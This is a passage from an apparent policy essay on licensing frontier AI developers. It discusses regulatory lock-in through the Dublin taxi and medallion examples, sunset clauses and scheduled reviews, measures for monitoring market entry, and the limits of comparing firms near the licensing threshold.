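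Dublin's taxi market is a counterexample to Kay's claim that the effects of restrictive licensing are irreversible. Kay wrote that Dublin's solution was to give new licenses to established operators, who could sell them to entrants. But an Irish court struck down a plan of that kind in 2000, and the government removed the limit on taxi licenses soon afterwards. The number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled within two years. Existing owners lost most of the value of their licenses and got only modest hardship payments.

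An AI license would probably not cap the number of developers, and the holder might not be allowed to sell it. The trap could still arise through share prices. If a license keeps competitors away, investors will pay more for companies that have one, and pension funds that bought shares at the higher price would lose money if Congress repealed the licensing law. Without a cap, that premium depends mostly on how costly and uncertain it is to get a license. Safeguards that help entrants therefore make the law easier to repeal, because incumbents have less to lose.

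A valuable license does have one advantage for safety, because a company that could lose a $1 million permit has a strong reason to obey the rules. An FTC working paper considers this kind of explanation for taxi medallions, as an alternative to the usual view that they simply enriched the first owners.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

An expiry date ends the licensing requirement unless the legislature votes to renew it. This weakens the trap if investors believe the requirement will end on that date. In the taxi example, a buyer who expected the limit to end in five years would pay about $216,000 for the medallion instead of $1 million, and would have much less reason to fight the limit's removal.

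Scheduled reviews have a discouraging record, however. Many American states regularly review their occupational licenses, but in 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons reported only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Every five years, Congress has to renew the FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies, and it has always done so, after the agency negotiates new terms with the industry. Renewals can therefore give incumbents another chance to shape the rules.

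Expiry also creates a safety risk, since a distracted Congress could let a useful law lapse. To limit that risk, the law could fall back to registration, with a power to stop dangerous releases. It could also require an outside body to publish a review at least a year before the renewal vote, using data that the licensed companies hadn't selected. The licensing trigger needs more frequent review than the rest of the law.

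Narechania and Sitaraman warn against waiting too long to regulate, because a growing industry gains the political power to block rules. But Tullock argues that a rule adopted early creates owners who will defend it. An early law with a real expiry date is a reasonable response to both problems.

### What to measure once a license is in force

A review will be of little use unless the authority starts collecting data before the law takes effect. Otherwise nobody will know how many companies were entering the market, or how fast prices were falling, before licenses were required.

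| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants per year | Companies releasing their first model above the trigger | Omits founders who gave up early |
| Approval time by firm size | Days from the first submission, for new and repeat applicants | Falls on paper if officials count only from a complete application |
| Refusals | Refusals, withdrawals and conditional approvals | Stays low if weak applicants never apply |
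| Market shares | Customers' spending and usage | The two can rank companies differently |
| Prices | The cost of completing a fixed set of tasks | Falls anyway as models become more efficient |
| Customer switching | Customers that moved most of their spending during the year | Misses those that use several suppliers and shift gradually |

The authority should report approval times separately for companies that have never held a license. Otherwise, quick approvals for incumbents' fifth or sixth models could lower the average and hide delays for new applicants. The authority should also record how long it waited for applicants to answer questions, since a start-up with a small staff may reply slowly, and reviewers aren't responsible for that delay.

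Even if prices fall by half after the law passes, the license may have kept them from falling further. To check, officials could compare the prices of licensed models with those of models just below the licensing threshold, or of similar models in countries without a license. A yearly survey could also ask founders and investors whether they had abandoned plans for a frontier model and why, though people who dislike a rule may exaggerate its effect.

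### Comparing companies near the trigger

Economists often study a rule by comparing companies just above and just below the threshold where it applies. If a license covers developers spending more than $1 billion a year, one that spends $1.05 billion should be much like one that spends $0.95 billion, except that it needs a license. If companies just above the threshold later released fewer models or raised less money than those just below it, the license would be a likely cause.

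The method needs many companies close to the line, and frontier AI may have only a dozen developers in total. Suppose there are three companies on each side, and three of the six release a new model within a year. The strongest evidence against the license would be that all three releases came from companies below the line, but chance would produce that result one time in twenty even if the license had no effect. Any weaker pattern would be almost no evidence, and one company's bad year could change the result.

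Companies can also choose which side of a threshold to be on. In France, where some labor rules begin at 50 employees, an unusually large number of companies stay just below that size. An AI developer that limits its spending to avoid a license may differ in ambition from one that accepts it, so comparing the two is no longer fair. The clustering of French companies below the threshold is still useful evidence that companies will give up some growth to avoid a rule.

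Comparing companies above and below the licensing threshold can exaggerate the license's harm to the market as a whole, because a company below the threshold may win customers from one that the license delays. The comparison also misses companies that never started.

Because there are so few developers and each may release several models a year, the authority could track individual models instead. It could compare how long models took to reach customers before and after the law, and how the same model fared in countries that require a license and countries that don't. Models from the same company aren't independent cases, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Detailed histories of the few companies that tried to enter, including those that failed, may be more informative than any average.
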